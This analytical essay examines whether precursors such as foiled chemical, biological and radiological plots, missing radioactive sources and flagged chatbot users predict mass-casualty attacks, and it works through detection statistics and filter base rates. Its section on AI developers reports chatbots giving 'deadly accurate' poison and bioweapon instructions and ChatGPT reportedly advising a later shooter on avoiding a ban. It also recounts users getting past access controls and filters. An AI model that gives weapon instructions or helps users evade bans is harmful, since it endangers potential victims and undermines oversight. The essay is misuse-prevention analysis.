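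Binder found that the yearly numbers of attacks and of "non-attacks" (plots that the plotters abandoned or somebody else stopped) do not track each other closely, and that much of the year-to-year variation comes from attacks. Apart from a cluster of events that China reported in 1998, attacks were unusually frequent in three periods, owing to Aum Shinrikyo in Japan in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place amid an active insurgency, and every attack since 2021 has been in Ukraine or Russia. Insurgents who add chemicals to an existing war have different aims and resources from a cell trying to poison a city in peacetime, so there is little reason to assume that the activity of one predicts that of the other.

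### What plotters could do

Binder concludes that the people in these cases generally lacked significant chemical or biological skill or experience. The conclusion is plausible, but the underlying data have large gaps. START's companion database covers 541 identified people who used or sought CBRN weapons between 1932 and 2024, and the education level of 393 of them is unknown. Of the other 148, 54 had some postgraduate education. That share may overstate how educated the whole group was, if reporters are more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of one.

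Formal education does not seem to matter much for smaller attacks. Twelve people acting alone each killed five or more people, 203 in total. All had criminal rather than ideological motives, and START found evidence of advanced education for only one. These cases show that a person with modest training can kill around a dozen people, but not that the same person could kill thousands.

The biological record is much smaller. About half the events involved toxins, which are poisons made by living things and do not spread from person to person. START has recorded no attack or attempted attack with any other kind of biological agent since 2011. Al-Qaeda had money and determination, but *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* (2019) describes the group's attempt to obtain anthrax bacteria in Afghanistan as "mildly serious", poorly carried out and without result.

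The exceptions worry Binder more. He found that sophisticated biological attempts were extremely rare and limited to criminal cases involving insiders, meaning people who already had access to a workplace with the right materials or equipment. An insider may already have the training, doesn't have to find a supplier, and can be in the laboratory without raising suspicion. The average for many untrained outsiders is therefore almost useless for estimating an insider's chances.

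### How plots come to light

The most detailed account of how plots fail, Dahl's *The Plots that Failed* (2011), covers terrorism in general. It analysed 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets from 1987 to October 2010, excluding those in Iraq and Afghanistan. Dahl counted an attack as unsuccessful if it never took place, or if it killed none of its intended victims and did no significant damage.

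Police, intelligence services or other outsiders stopped 128 of the 176 plots. Another 15 failed when attempted, and the plotters called off nine. Dahl could not establish why the remaining 24 did not succeed. Foiled plots outnumber failed and abandoned ones combined by more than five to one, but he notes that abandoned plots may only seem rare because people seldom hear about them.

He then looked at what had exposed the 128 foiled plots. Some appear in more than one row below.

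| What helped to expose the plot | Planned or aimed at targets in the US (89) | Overseas (39) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intercepted calls, emails or internet activity | 11 | 6 |
| A chance encounter with police or other officials | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
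| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| The plotters' own public threats | 5 | 0 |

Dahl concludes that authorities usually stop plots because somebody tells them precisely what the plotters are doing, rather than because an analyst pieces together faint clues. This is encouraging for stopping groups, but less so for stopping a capable person who tells nobody, recruits nobody and buys nothing from a stranger, since three quarters of the foiled domestic plots came to light at least partly through other people. Dahl also points out that he studied only plots that failed. Informants and tips may have been just as common in plots that succeeded.

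*CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry* used POICN to examine the same question for unconventional weapons. It found that successful interdictions often involved surveillance, or searches for which police had to show probable cause, but that the reason they succeeded was often unknown. In those cases it is hard to tell which barrier worked, which is the main thing analysts might learn from a foiled plot.

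Luck also affects which plots are discovered. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) recounts a 2004 case in which FBI agents investigating a man for internet extortion searched his home and found materials for hand grenades and items for extracting ricin, a toxin from castor beans. No public record suggests that anyone had suspected him of terrorism. A database of plots could include his case only because he was investigated for an unrelated crime, and it would omit a more careful person who had the same materials.

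Five plotters or groups in Dahl's data were discovered because they made threats. In 1999, one man wrote to judges in Colorado threatening to "wage biological warfare", and police who searched his home in Florida found materials for making ricin. A threatening letter can therefore be a precursor, even though most people capable of a serious attack have good reason not to announce it.

### Missing radioactive material

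Partial acquisition is easier to count when states have to keep track of the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states report nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped official control. It recorded 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The IAEA judged 359, or nearly 8 per cent, likely to involve trafficking or malicious use. It judged 68 per cent unlikely to involve either and could not determine the intent behind the other 24 per cent.

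The 359 cases include smuggling for money, so not all of them were planned attacks. If every undetermined case also belonged in this group, it would make up about a third of the incidents. The share linked to an intended attack could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to about a third, which is too wide a range to be much use in estimating risk.

Many thefts have an ordinary financial motive. The IAEA says thieves may take devices containing radioactive sources to sell them whole or as scrap (American Nuclear Society, *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, 2026). A thief who wants the metal may not know or care that the device contains a radioactive source. Other incidents start at scrapyards, when a discarded source contaminates recycled metal.

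Few of the incidents reported each year appear to involve trafficking or malicious use. Of the 147 reported in 2024, the IAEA (2025) considered three likely to involve either and could not determine the intent in 21. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of earlier events.

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar difficulty when they flag a suspicious request, because the customer may be a vaccine researcher who has not supplied the right paperwork or someone who should never receive the order. A count of flags would include both, so researchers would need to follow up on individual customers before they could infer much about attacks from it. When radioactive material goes missing, investigators can at least look for it, but after a refused DNA order they may have only the request to investigate.

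### A ricin case in India

In May 2026 India's National Investigation Agency charged three men over what it called a bioterrorism conspiracy linked to Islamic State. The Indian Express (2026) describes the case as the country's first attempted ricin attack.

The newspaper's account includes only modest physical evidence. On 7 November 2025, anti-terrorism police in Gujarat stopped a car at a toll plaza and recovered three guns and four litres of castor oil from a Hyderabad medical graduate. The account mentions no seizure of ricin.

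The charges, which a court had yet to test, go much further. Investigators say that the man had turned his home into a secret laboratory to prepare ricin from castor seeds, and that the group planned to poison large numbers of people in public places. They say his foreign handler had promised to make him Islamic State's leader in South Asia. The other two men allegedly scouted locations, took an oath of allegiance and handled money and illegal weapons.

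If the allegations are true, the group had passed several barriers, since it had intent, money, outside support, weapons and access to the raw material for a toxin. It had not, on this account, shown that it could produce ricin in a usable form or quantity, and it would still have had to get the poison into a large number of people before anyone intervened. Either step could have failed, and because the police stopped the plot, we can't know whether it would have.

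Past cases suggest that the remaining steps are difficult. START's database contained 123 biological events up to 2020, which killed 19 people in total, and ricin was the most common agent. If the charges are right, the case is a precursor, but nothing made public in May 2026 shows that it was one event away from thousands of deaths, and the guns might have been the more immediate danger.

Early claims about quantity can be unreliable, as an American case shows. In 2014 the FBI arrested a Californian who had obtained rosary peas, which contain the toxin abrin. Prosecutors said that agents had recovered between 1,000 and 2,000 lethal doses from his flat. According to the National Academies, the judge later found that they "never had any reliable basis" for the figure. A database that recorded the first claim but missed the correction would make the plot look far closer to mass killing than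 the evidence supported.

### Aum Shinrikyo before Tokyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult, is the best test of whether failed attempts predict a later attack, because it had so many failures. *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) lists anthrax, botulinum toxin, cholera, Ebola and Q fever among the cult's unsuccessful biological experiments of the 1990s. The cult had more success with chemistry and produced the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 its members released it in Matsumoto, where seven people died in the immediate aftermath. In March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing about a dozen people and affecting thousands more.

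An analyst working in early 1995 would have known little about the cult's earlier attempts. The extent of its biological work emerged only after the subway attack, when investigators went through its history. Police in Matsumoto had at first suspected a local resident whose wife was among the victims. The detection rate for the biological attempts was close to zero before the Tokyo attack, which is the period that matters for using precursors as a warning.

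Even with complete information, an analyst would have found the cult's biological failures ambiguous. They suggest that the group was bad at making weapons, but also that it wanted them enough to keep trying until something worked. An analyst could have correctly estimated that the cult was very unlikely to succeed with biological weapons and still have missed the danger, because the cult took a different route.

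The Matsumoto attack was far more informative. It showed that the perpetrators could make a nerve agent, were willing to use it on strangers and could avoid arrest afterwards. Anyone who had connected the attack to the cult would have had strong grounds to expect another from the same group, without having to estimate how often such groups arise.

The Matsumoto attack would also have been a fair guide to the number of deaths in Tokyo, and a better one than the cult's ambitions. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* reports that the cult's leader hoped to start a war between the United States and Japan and bring down the Japanese government, and that the cult produced the sarin for the subway attack in haste. More time might have made the attack much deadlier. But neither attack killed thousands, so together they show that one small sarin attack can precede another. They don't show how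 close the cult came to a catastrophe.

Aum is also a biased starting point, since people study its failed biological experiments because of its later sarin attacks. Al-Qaeda also tried and failed to develop anthrax, then killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked aircraft. These two cases can't establish how often a failed biological project leads to a mass killing by other means, because groups that failed and then did nothing are the hardest to find.

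### Who gets caught

Foiled plots are a biased sample because the mistakes that lead to an arrest would often ruin an attack too. Someone who boasts to strangers, trusts an informant or leaves a trail of purchases is easier to catch and probably worse at building weapons. The record therefore underrepresents careful, well-trained plotters, who are more dangerous.

In a hypothetical set of 100 plots, ten are competent, and police stop 80 per cent of the incompetent plots and 20 per cent of the competent ones. Of the 74 plots they stop, two are competent, or about 3 per cent. Of the 26 that escape, eight are competent, or about 31 per cent. An analyst who assumed that the plots that escaped resembled the foiled ones would underestimate the share of competent plots among them roughly tenfold.

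This argument has a limit, because competent plotters who escape the police should eventually carry out attacks, and an attack that kills thousands is hard to miss. If eight competent plots really escaped every year and each had even a one in ten chance of killing thousands, there would be a catastrophe in most years. Thirty-five years of data rule that out. Such plotters must be very rare, run into barriers too, or give up. Selection could still hide a plotter who is almost certain to kill thousands if one appears only every few decades, which is the case that matters here, but it couldn't hide a large number of them.

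Undercover operations distort the sample in a different way, by supplying what a plotter could not have obtained alone. In 2004 a Tennessee man tried to get sarin and explosives from an undercover FBI agent after a member of the public had reported his rants. He claimed to have made mustard agent, but the National Academies found no evidence that he had. The sting made his case look like an advanced attempt at acquisition by giving him an apparently willing supplier of a nerve agent, which he might otherwise have spent years looking for.

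Four years later another man offered an FBI informant 62 pounds of sodium cyanide. This time the material was real, and how he got it remains unexplained. It isn't clear that he meant to use it himself, though he admitted to second thoughts because the buyer would probably put it to a bad purpose. A database may record both cases as interrupted acquisitions, but they are quite different evidence about the barriers that remain, since the first man had the intent but no weapon.

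The police also influence how far a plot gets. The FBI placed two informants among six men later accused of planning to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey, and watched the group for 15 months. Agents arrested the men when two of them tried to buy automatic rifles. Dahl suggests that if the case had arisen a few years earlier, the FBI might have made arrests much sooner. The same men would then have appeared in the record as a group with a worrying video and no attempt to buy weapons. The stage at which a plot ends depends partly on when the police decide to act, so it is a poor measure of how far the plotters could have gone.

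The people caught in stings may still have been dangerous, since some might otherwise have found a real supplier or turned to a weapon they could get. But an analyst should ask which steps they completed without government help before assigning them a chance of passage.

### What failed plots still reveal

Binder argues that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. He has a good point if the aim is to learn what plotters wanted and what stopped them, rather than to estimate how many catastrophes to expect.

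Failed plots are direct evidence of demand. Between 2015 and 2020, when Islamic State was expanding its operations abroad, START recorded 36 plots that were abandoned or foiled. Even if most of the plotters were incapable, these cases are evidence that people continued to seek these weapons, so a tool that lowered the skill required would have some users. But we can't tell how many from a count of plots, because the count also depends on how hard the police are looking.

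The cases also show that some would-be attackers switch weapons when they meet an obstacle. Of 32 CBRN plots that START knows the plotters abandoned, 12 led to a later plot with conventional weapons. An Islamic State cell in Sydney in 2017 dropped its plan for a chemical attack, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then returned to chemicals before police stopped it. A barrier that makes people give up on chemical weapons may lead them to use explosives instead. Binder raises the possibility that a government might prefer some plotters to persist with an unconventional weapon they are unlikely to master.

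How much a failure reveals about the barriers depends on who failed. An untrained person's failure to make a toxin at home shows only that the task is too hard for people with similar skills and equipment. Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and several years, and it succeeded with sarin but failed with biological weapons. That failure is much stronger evidence that biological weapons posed real difficulties, because the cult had advantages that caught plotters usually lack. However, Aum is only one organisation, and it worked with the knowledge and equipment of the early 1990s.

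## Weapons-related questions and blocked misuse seen by AI developers

Police usually learn of a plot because the plotters recruit somebody, buy something or confide in an informant. A company that runs an AI chatbot may encounter a plotter earlier, while he is alone and still asking questions. Its logs could therefore include some of the people missing from databases of foiled plots. But they also include everyone who asked similar questions for other reasons, and the company seldom finds out what any of them did next.

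### From a question to an attack

Someone who asks a chatbot about nerve agents may be curious, testing the system, doing research, indulging a fantasy, intending to hurt people, or already preparing to. The table shows what a developer can learn about each case.

| Reason for asking | What the developer may see | What it usually cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curiosity | A few questions, perhaps after a film or a news story | Whether the interest will last |
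| Testing | Many similar requests in a short time | Whether the tester will report a flaw or use it |
| Research | Long technical exchanges, data and draft papers | What the results are for |
| Fantasy | Violent talk, sometimes over months | Whether the user would ever act |
| Intent | A stated wish to harm someone | Whether the user means it, and who else has the same wish but keeps quiet |
| Preparation | Requests for help with something that the user is building | Purchases, accomplices and practical work that the user doesn't mention |

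People don't necessarily move down this list in order. A plotter may start anywhere on it, and most people who ask out of curiosity presumably go no further.

Stated intent is a poor guide to danger, as Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, explains in a threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Someone who openly announces a plan to kill is often unsophisticated, while a more capable person can make each request look like ordinary science. The person asking may not even know the purpose of the work. Most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, assumed that their research was basic or defensive. If one of them had been able to ask a chatbot for help, there would have been no harmful intent to detect.

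A developer sees a user's preparations only if the user brings them to the chatbot. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to work out why. If the test had gone well, the group would have had less reason to mention it. Developers may therefore hear more about failures than successes, while the public hears mostly about successful attacks.

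### The Wall Street Journal's investigation

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons (CybersecAsia, *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*, 2026). The Journal's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons (Pearl, *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, 2026).

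ChatGPT answered at least some of these questions. Employees said that a high school biology student could have followed some of the instructions. Specialists in biology and terrorism reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate".

The number is hard to use because summaries of the investigation give different periods for it. Pearl places the questions in the summer of 2025. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* counts them from that summer onwards, while a Romanian summary, Mediafax's *WSJ*, dates several of the most disturbing exchanges to early 2026. "Hundreds" in three months is a much higher rate than "hundreds" in a year. The number also includes only people whom OpenAI noticed, so it is a minimum for how many asked.

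Little is publicly known about who these people were. Mediafax mentions one who asked how to make measles resistant to the vaccine, and another who asked how to make ricin and mentioned killing his parents. The second user gave the clearest sign of intent, but apparently referred to only two victims. The first asked about something that could harm far more people, but the public accounts don't show that he wanted to harm anyone or had access to a laboratory. An analyst who counted only people trying to kill thousands would leave out the second user and might have to guess about the first.

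The predominance of poisons also weakens the link with catastrophe, since a question about poison is more naturally a precursor of an ordinary murder.

Some of the users may have been testing the system. CybersecAsia reports that other companies' chatbots received similar requests, and that it was unclear whether the senders were malicious or testers. Pearl reads the Journal as strongly implying that the ChatGPT questions came from ordinary use rather than an official exercise. Ordinary users could still include novelists, curious teenagers and people who wanted to see what they could get the chatbot to say.

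Company policy partly determines how many dangerous questions a model answers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI internally classed GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with little education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. If a company wants fewer refusals, its models will probably answer a larger share of dangerous questions, even if users ask the same questions as before.

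### What OpenAI did about them

OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities, people familiar with the matter told the Journal, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. US law did not require OpenAI to report the users.

Three months earlier, OpenAI had published its rule for notifying the police in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context because software may not fully capture what a user intends. Staff may dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It says it applies its criteria flexibly because a dangerous user may never mention a target, method or date.

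This rule suits shootings better than biological attacks. Someone who owns a gun can act on the day he decides to, but making a biological weapon would probably take months, and for most of that time an attack would not be imminent in any ordinary sense. By the time it was imminent, the person planning it might have nothing left to ask a chatbot.

Counting a ban as a foiled plot would also be a mistake. Police who stop a plot usually arrest someone and seize whatever he has collected, whereas a banned user stays free, keeps any instructions he has already received and can go to another chatbot. A ban might therefore delay a serious user by only a few hours.

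The decision not to refer these cases also made them less useful for research. Investigators could have visited the users and found out how many had bought materials, had a laboratory, or were just showing off. Without that information, the Journal's findings are good evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards sometimes failed, but almost no evidence of how likely the users were to attack anyone.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

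Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse the company had disrupted since December 2025. As far as the company knew, no business had previously published evidence that customers might be misusing its services to develop biological weapons. The report's biology section describes five cases.

| Research | What Claude contributed |
| --- | --- |
| Altering the chikungunya virus, planned at a military research institute | Anthropic's filter blocked the grant application, but Claude later edited some of the research documents |
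| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis, from the company's weakest models |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | A complete draft of a grant application, in about an hour |
| A collection of venom molecules, intended for new medicines | Help with building the collection and optimising the molecules |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Help with the research and with progress reports that the researcher wanted kept vague |

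All five cases involved working scientists, and none was openly trying to make a weapon. Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger.

Each project had a plausible peaceful use. The poxvirus application, for example, proposed to confirm that removing a gene makes the virus weaker. That could help somebody design a vaccine, but knowing what the gene does could also help somebody preserve or strengthen its effect. Anthropic's filter let the last three projects through with little or no interference. The company says it designed the filter mainly to keep novices from obtaining known biological weapons, whereas these users were experts working on something else.

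Some of the bans had little to do with biology. Anthropic says it banned the researchers in the last two cases for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer the service. It might not have banned a researcher doing identical work in a permitted country. The number of banned accounts is therefore hard to use as a measure of biological danger without knowing how many bans were for reasons like this.

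Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were "ordinary civilian science", though some had notable potential for harm. This is more useful than the five cases in one respect, because it gives some idea of how much harmless work surrounds the worrying work. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the efforts had that potential. The search also covered only those institutions, so it doesn't indicate how many terrorists or lone individuals ask Claude about pathogens.

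The five cases can't fill that gap because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. It considers them evidence that researchers linked to adversarial states routinely get around its access controls, but explicitly not evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* misleadingly says the cases provide evidence of what the models can do but don't show that anybody would use that ability to build a weapon. In the report, Anthropic says this about laboratory tests of its models, and offers the cases as evidence of how people actually use the models, which such tests leave out.

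### Whether any of these were near misses

None of these cases was a near miss in the strict sense of being one event short of catastrophe. There is no public evidence that the people who questioned ChatGPT had materials, a laboratory or relevant training. Some of the scientists had all three, but there is no evidence that they wanted to kill anyone. Several things would have to change before a curious user could become a mass killer. For a virologist, a change of purpose might be enough, but that would be a very large change, and his government would probably be the one to decide on it.

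(The bird flu research could also cause a catastrophe by accident, as Anthropic points out. That would be a disaster of a different kind, since nobody would have intended it.)

The developers could not establish that these people were on a path towards an attack, and calling all the cases near misses would assume that they were. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*, an entry in a public monitor of AI harms, partly makes this assumption. Its text, which is labelled "AI generated", classes the Journal's findings as an incident instead of a hazard because people could have used the answers to cause harm. The entry also combines hundreds of users, so an analyst could count one case or hundreds, and neither figure would be the number of people who had tried to make a weapon.

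The Yemeni rocket group is a better example of a near miss, although it involved a conventional weapon. Its members had expertise and hardware, and they launched a weapon. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of their requests. The company has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon, but it has evidence that they had built simulation software that would keep working without Claude. The bans therefore took away a useful assistant but did not end the programme.

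### Ten plotters among a million users

Even a very accurate filter mostly flags innocent people when plotters are rare. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, ten of whom are planning an attack, and a filter catches 95 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. On average, it flags 9.5 plotters and about 1,000 other users, so about 0.94 per cent of the users it flags are plotters.

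In this example, more than 99 per cent of the people the filter flags are innocent, even though it catches 95 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags only one innocent user in a thousand. This happens because plotters are a tiny share of all users, which is easy to overlook when judging a filter by its error rates.

Before the filter runs, the odds that a given user is a plotter are about 1 to 100,000. A plotter is 0.95/0.001 = 950 times as likely as an innocent user to set off the filter, so a flag multiplies the odds by 950, to about 1 to 105.

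Suppose staff then read all the flagged conversations, keeping 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly keeping 5 per cent of the others. That leaves 8.55 plotters and 50 innocent users, so about 15 per cent of the remaining flags are real. The review multiplies the odds that a flag is real by another 0.9/0.05 = 18. It also wrongly clears nearly one of the plotters the filter caught, so the two stages together miss about 1.5 of the ten.

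For half of the remaining flags to be real, the reviewers would have to keep fewer than 1 per cent of the innocent users while keeping 90 per cent of the plotters. That would be difficult, because the filter sends them the innocent users whose conversations most resemble plotting, such as a thriller writer with a detailed scene about poisoning a reservoir. Reviewers who read the same words may well make the same mistake. If they wrongly kept 30 per cent of the innocent users instead of 5 per cent, only about 3 per cent of the remaining flags would be real.

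A second review therefore helps most when the reviewers have a different kind of information. Learning that the user has published six thrillers, or has just bought laboratory equipment under a false name, could change their estimate of how likely misuse is far more than rereading the conversation would.

The number of flags is also a poor measure of the number of plotters. The next table keeps the original error rates and changes only the number of plotters among the million users.

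| Plotters | Flags from the filter | Share real | Flags left after review | Share real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,001 | 0.1% | 51 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 1,010 | 0.9% | 59 | 15% |
| 100 | 1,095 | 8.7% | 135 | 63% |

A hundred times as many plotters would raise the number of flags by only 9 per cent, which a developer could easily mistake for ordinary fluctuation. The same increase would more than double the number of cases left after review. Reviewed cases are therefore a better proxy than raw flags, although they still rise much less than the number of plotters.

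Ten plotters per million users is also almost certainly too many if the plot is to kill thousands. It would mean 5,000 such people on a service with 500 million users, while START's database gains about 17 CBRN events a year worldwide. If there were instead 50 plotters among the 500 million, the same filter would produce about half a million false flags, and roughly one flag in 10,500 would be real. After the review, about one in 590 would be real. If the company then reported to the police everyone still flagged, about 25,000 of those people would be innocent.

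This is a good reason for a developer not to report every flagged user, but it is weaker when a user says he wants to kill his parents and asks how to make ricin, because most flagged users give no such evidence of intent.

### Attackers who had used a chatbot

Smaller attacks happen often enough that a few have been linked to people who had asked a chatbot for information. On 1 January 2025, a serving US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, shooting himself just before the explosion. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

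On 17 May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to look for information about explosives. They also accused another man of supplying him with materials.

The Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombers both asked a chatbot about explosives before their attacks, so some people who ask such questions do go on to use explosives. It is much less clear that the chatbots made a difference. The Las Vegas bomber was in the special forces and the Palm Springs bomber allegedly had a supplier, so either man might have managed with a search engine.

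Neither attack killed anyone except the attacker. A question about explosives is also a poor guide to who might release a pathogen, because a bomber with instructions and materials has already overcome much of the difficulty, while a would-be biological attacker with instructions still has most of the difficult work ahead.

The questions that precede an attack may not be about weapons. Pearl cites a New York Times report that members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles and then used the motorcycles in an attack. A filter for weapons questions probably wouldn't have flagged theirs, and it shouldn't have, since almost everyone who asks about motorcycles has a harmless purpose.

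In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). On 10 February 2026, the account's holder, an 18-year-old, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and an educator at a school, and then herself, as Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports.

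OpenAI considered telling the police but decided against it because it had found no imminent and credible risk. It also said that unannounced police visits can be distressing and raise privacy concerns. About a dozen employees had debated the case, and some had urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. Lawsuits filed since then claim that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The province has also sued the company for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

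In this case, the detection system identified a future killer months ahead, but staff could not agree on whether she meant what she said. She had talked about mass violence with ChatGPT for months, according to a Mother Jones investigation described in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026). Such talk could be a fantasy or the early part of a plan, and more of it doesn't necessarily show which.

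The police had once removed guns from the shooter's home and later returned them, and they knew about her history of mental health problems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. OpenAI had her conversations. Together, the police records and the conversations would have been far stronger evidence than either was alone, because each contained information the other lacked.

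The ban may have achieved little. ChatGPT reportedly gave her tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). This suggests that she kept using ChatGPT after the ban.

One attacker's history isn't enough to judge how strongly a ban for violent talk predicts violence. One would also need to know how many of the people OpenAI banned for similar talk never hurt anyone. If there were 1,000 such people for each attacker, reporting everyone banned would have meant 1,000 mistaken reports for a chance to prevent eight deaths. People would disagree about whether that is acceptable. The Straits Times quotes a specialist in youth violence who called the decision a "missed opportunity", and a human rights lawyer who warned against turning AI companies into a private surveillance wing of the police.

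### Whether cyber misuse is a better proxy

Cyberattacks come closer to meeting the conditions for a proxy because small and large intrusions increasingly use the same tools. Anthropic reports that the operators in its cyber cases, from lone individuals to state agencies, worked in similar ways. They used software that directs several AI agents through the stages of an attack, and versions of this software are freely available. The company says an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. If a lone criminal and an intelligence service break into networks by the same method, the criminal's success rate is some evidence about what the intelligence service could do.

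Small and large intrusions can also share causes because the damage depends partly on luck, as a worker's injuries do after a fall. One group of criminals in Anthropic's report broke into a software provider and used that access to steal data from about 200 of its customers. The same intrusion at a company that held no customer data would have been a minor crime. Biology has no equivalent, because an attempt to make ricin won't produce a contagious virus by chance.

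Developers can also see much more of a cyberattack than of a biological attack, where most of the work happens in a laboratory, out of their sight. In most of the operations that Anthropic describes, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, so the logs may record the search for a target, the break-in and the theft. A developer could in principle count how many of the operations it detected got past each stage. If it detected 100 operations, of which 40 broke into a network and 10 stole data, then 10 per cent of the detected operations got from start to theft. Victims' reports could provide a partial check on that figure.

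The logs are still incomplete. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group seeking help with malware, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards were less consistent when the group's purpose was harder to see. The most careful operators are probably underrepresented in the logs, as they are among foiled plots.

Even a complete count of data thefts would be weak evidence about the risk of mass killing. Stealing data from a network has a clear financial reward. To kill thousands of people through a network, an attacker would have to want to do so and be able to cause physical damage, for example at a power station or a chemical plant. At one energy company, intruders claimed that they could control the current in electric car chargers at customers' homes. If so, they had reached equipment that could affect people physically, yet Anthropic describes the group's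 aim as extortion. A thousand more intrusions for ransom would be good evidence that networks are easy to enter, but would not show how many attackers want to kill or how often they could turn access into physical damage.

Cyber misuse is a poor proxy for biological attacks because hackers need no pathogens, laboratory or practical skill with either. The main barrier the two share is the developer's control over who can use its models. Some of the hackers and some of the biologists in Anthropic's report reached Claude despite bans and restrictions on their countries. A weakness in those controls exposed by fraud or data theft could therefore matter for biology too, even though the number of thefts does not.

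## What a rising or falling count shows

Police forces, the IAEA and AI developers publish counts of precursors, such as foiled plots, stolen radioactive sources and banned accounts. A count can rise from one year to the next because there were more precursors or because people looked harder for them, and an analyst has to know which before reading a trend from it.

### Records and the events behind them

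If every record is genuine, the number of precursors on record depends on two things:

recorded precursors = precursors that occur × detection rate.

Suppose that records rise from 40 to 80 in a year while the detection rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent. The number of precursors is 200 in both years (40/0.2 and 80/0.4), so better detection explains the whole rise in records. If records had stayed at 40 while detection doubled, the number of precursors would have halved to 100, even though the count was flat.

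For a given count, the detection rate also determines how many precursors went unnoticed. One hundred records imply 200 precursors, 100 of them unnoticed, if the detection rate is 50 per cent, but only about 111 precursors, 11 of them unnoticed, if it is 90 per cent. Two countries could therefore each report 100 foiled plots while one had nine times as many undiscovered plots as the other.

(If some records are false alarms, the analyst has to remove those first.)

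### More plotters or better police

A doubling of foiled plots could mean twice as many plots, or police who stop twice as large a share of them. The number of completed attacks can help distinguish the two. Suppose 100 plots begin in a year. Police stop 20, five end in attacks and the other 75 collapse. If the number of plots doubles and nothing else changes, there will be 40 foiled plots and ten attacks. If police instead stop twice as large a share, there will be 40 foiled plots and about four attacks. This comparison works for bombings and shootings but not for catastrophic misuse, because there are no completed cases to count.

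Another approach is to hold the search effort steady. A developer that improves its filter could keep running the old version on a sample of conversations for measurement. If the old filter flags as many users as before and the new one flags twice as many, the rise probably comes from the new filter. The old filter will still lose accuracy if plotters learn to phrase their questions differently. Police can't rerun last year's investigations, but they can report how many officers, informants and tips they had.

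A source that does not depend on the same searches is also useful. If police record more poison plots, one could check whether suppliers have reported more suspicious orders, or hospitals more deliberate poisonings. Agreement between them supports a real increase only if they weren't all reacting to the same news story.

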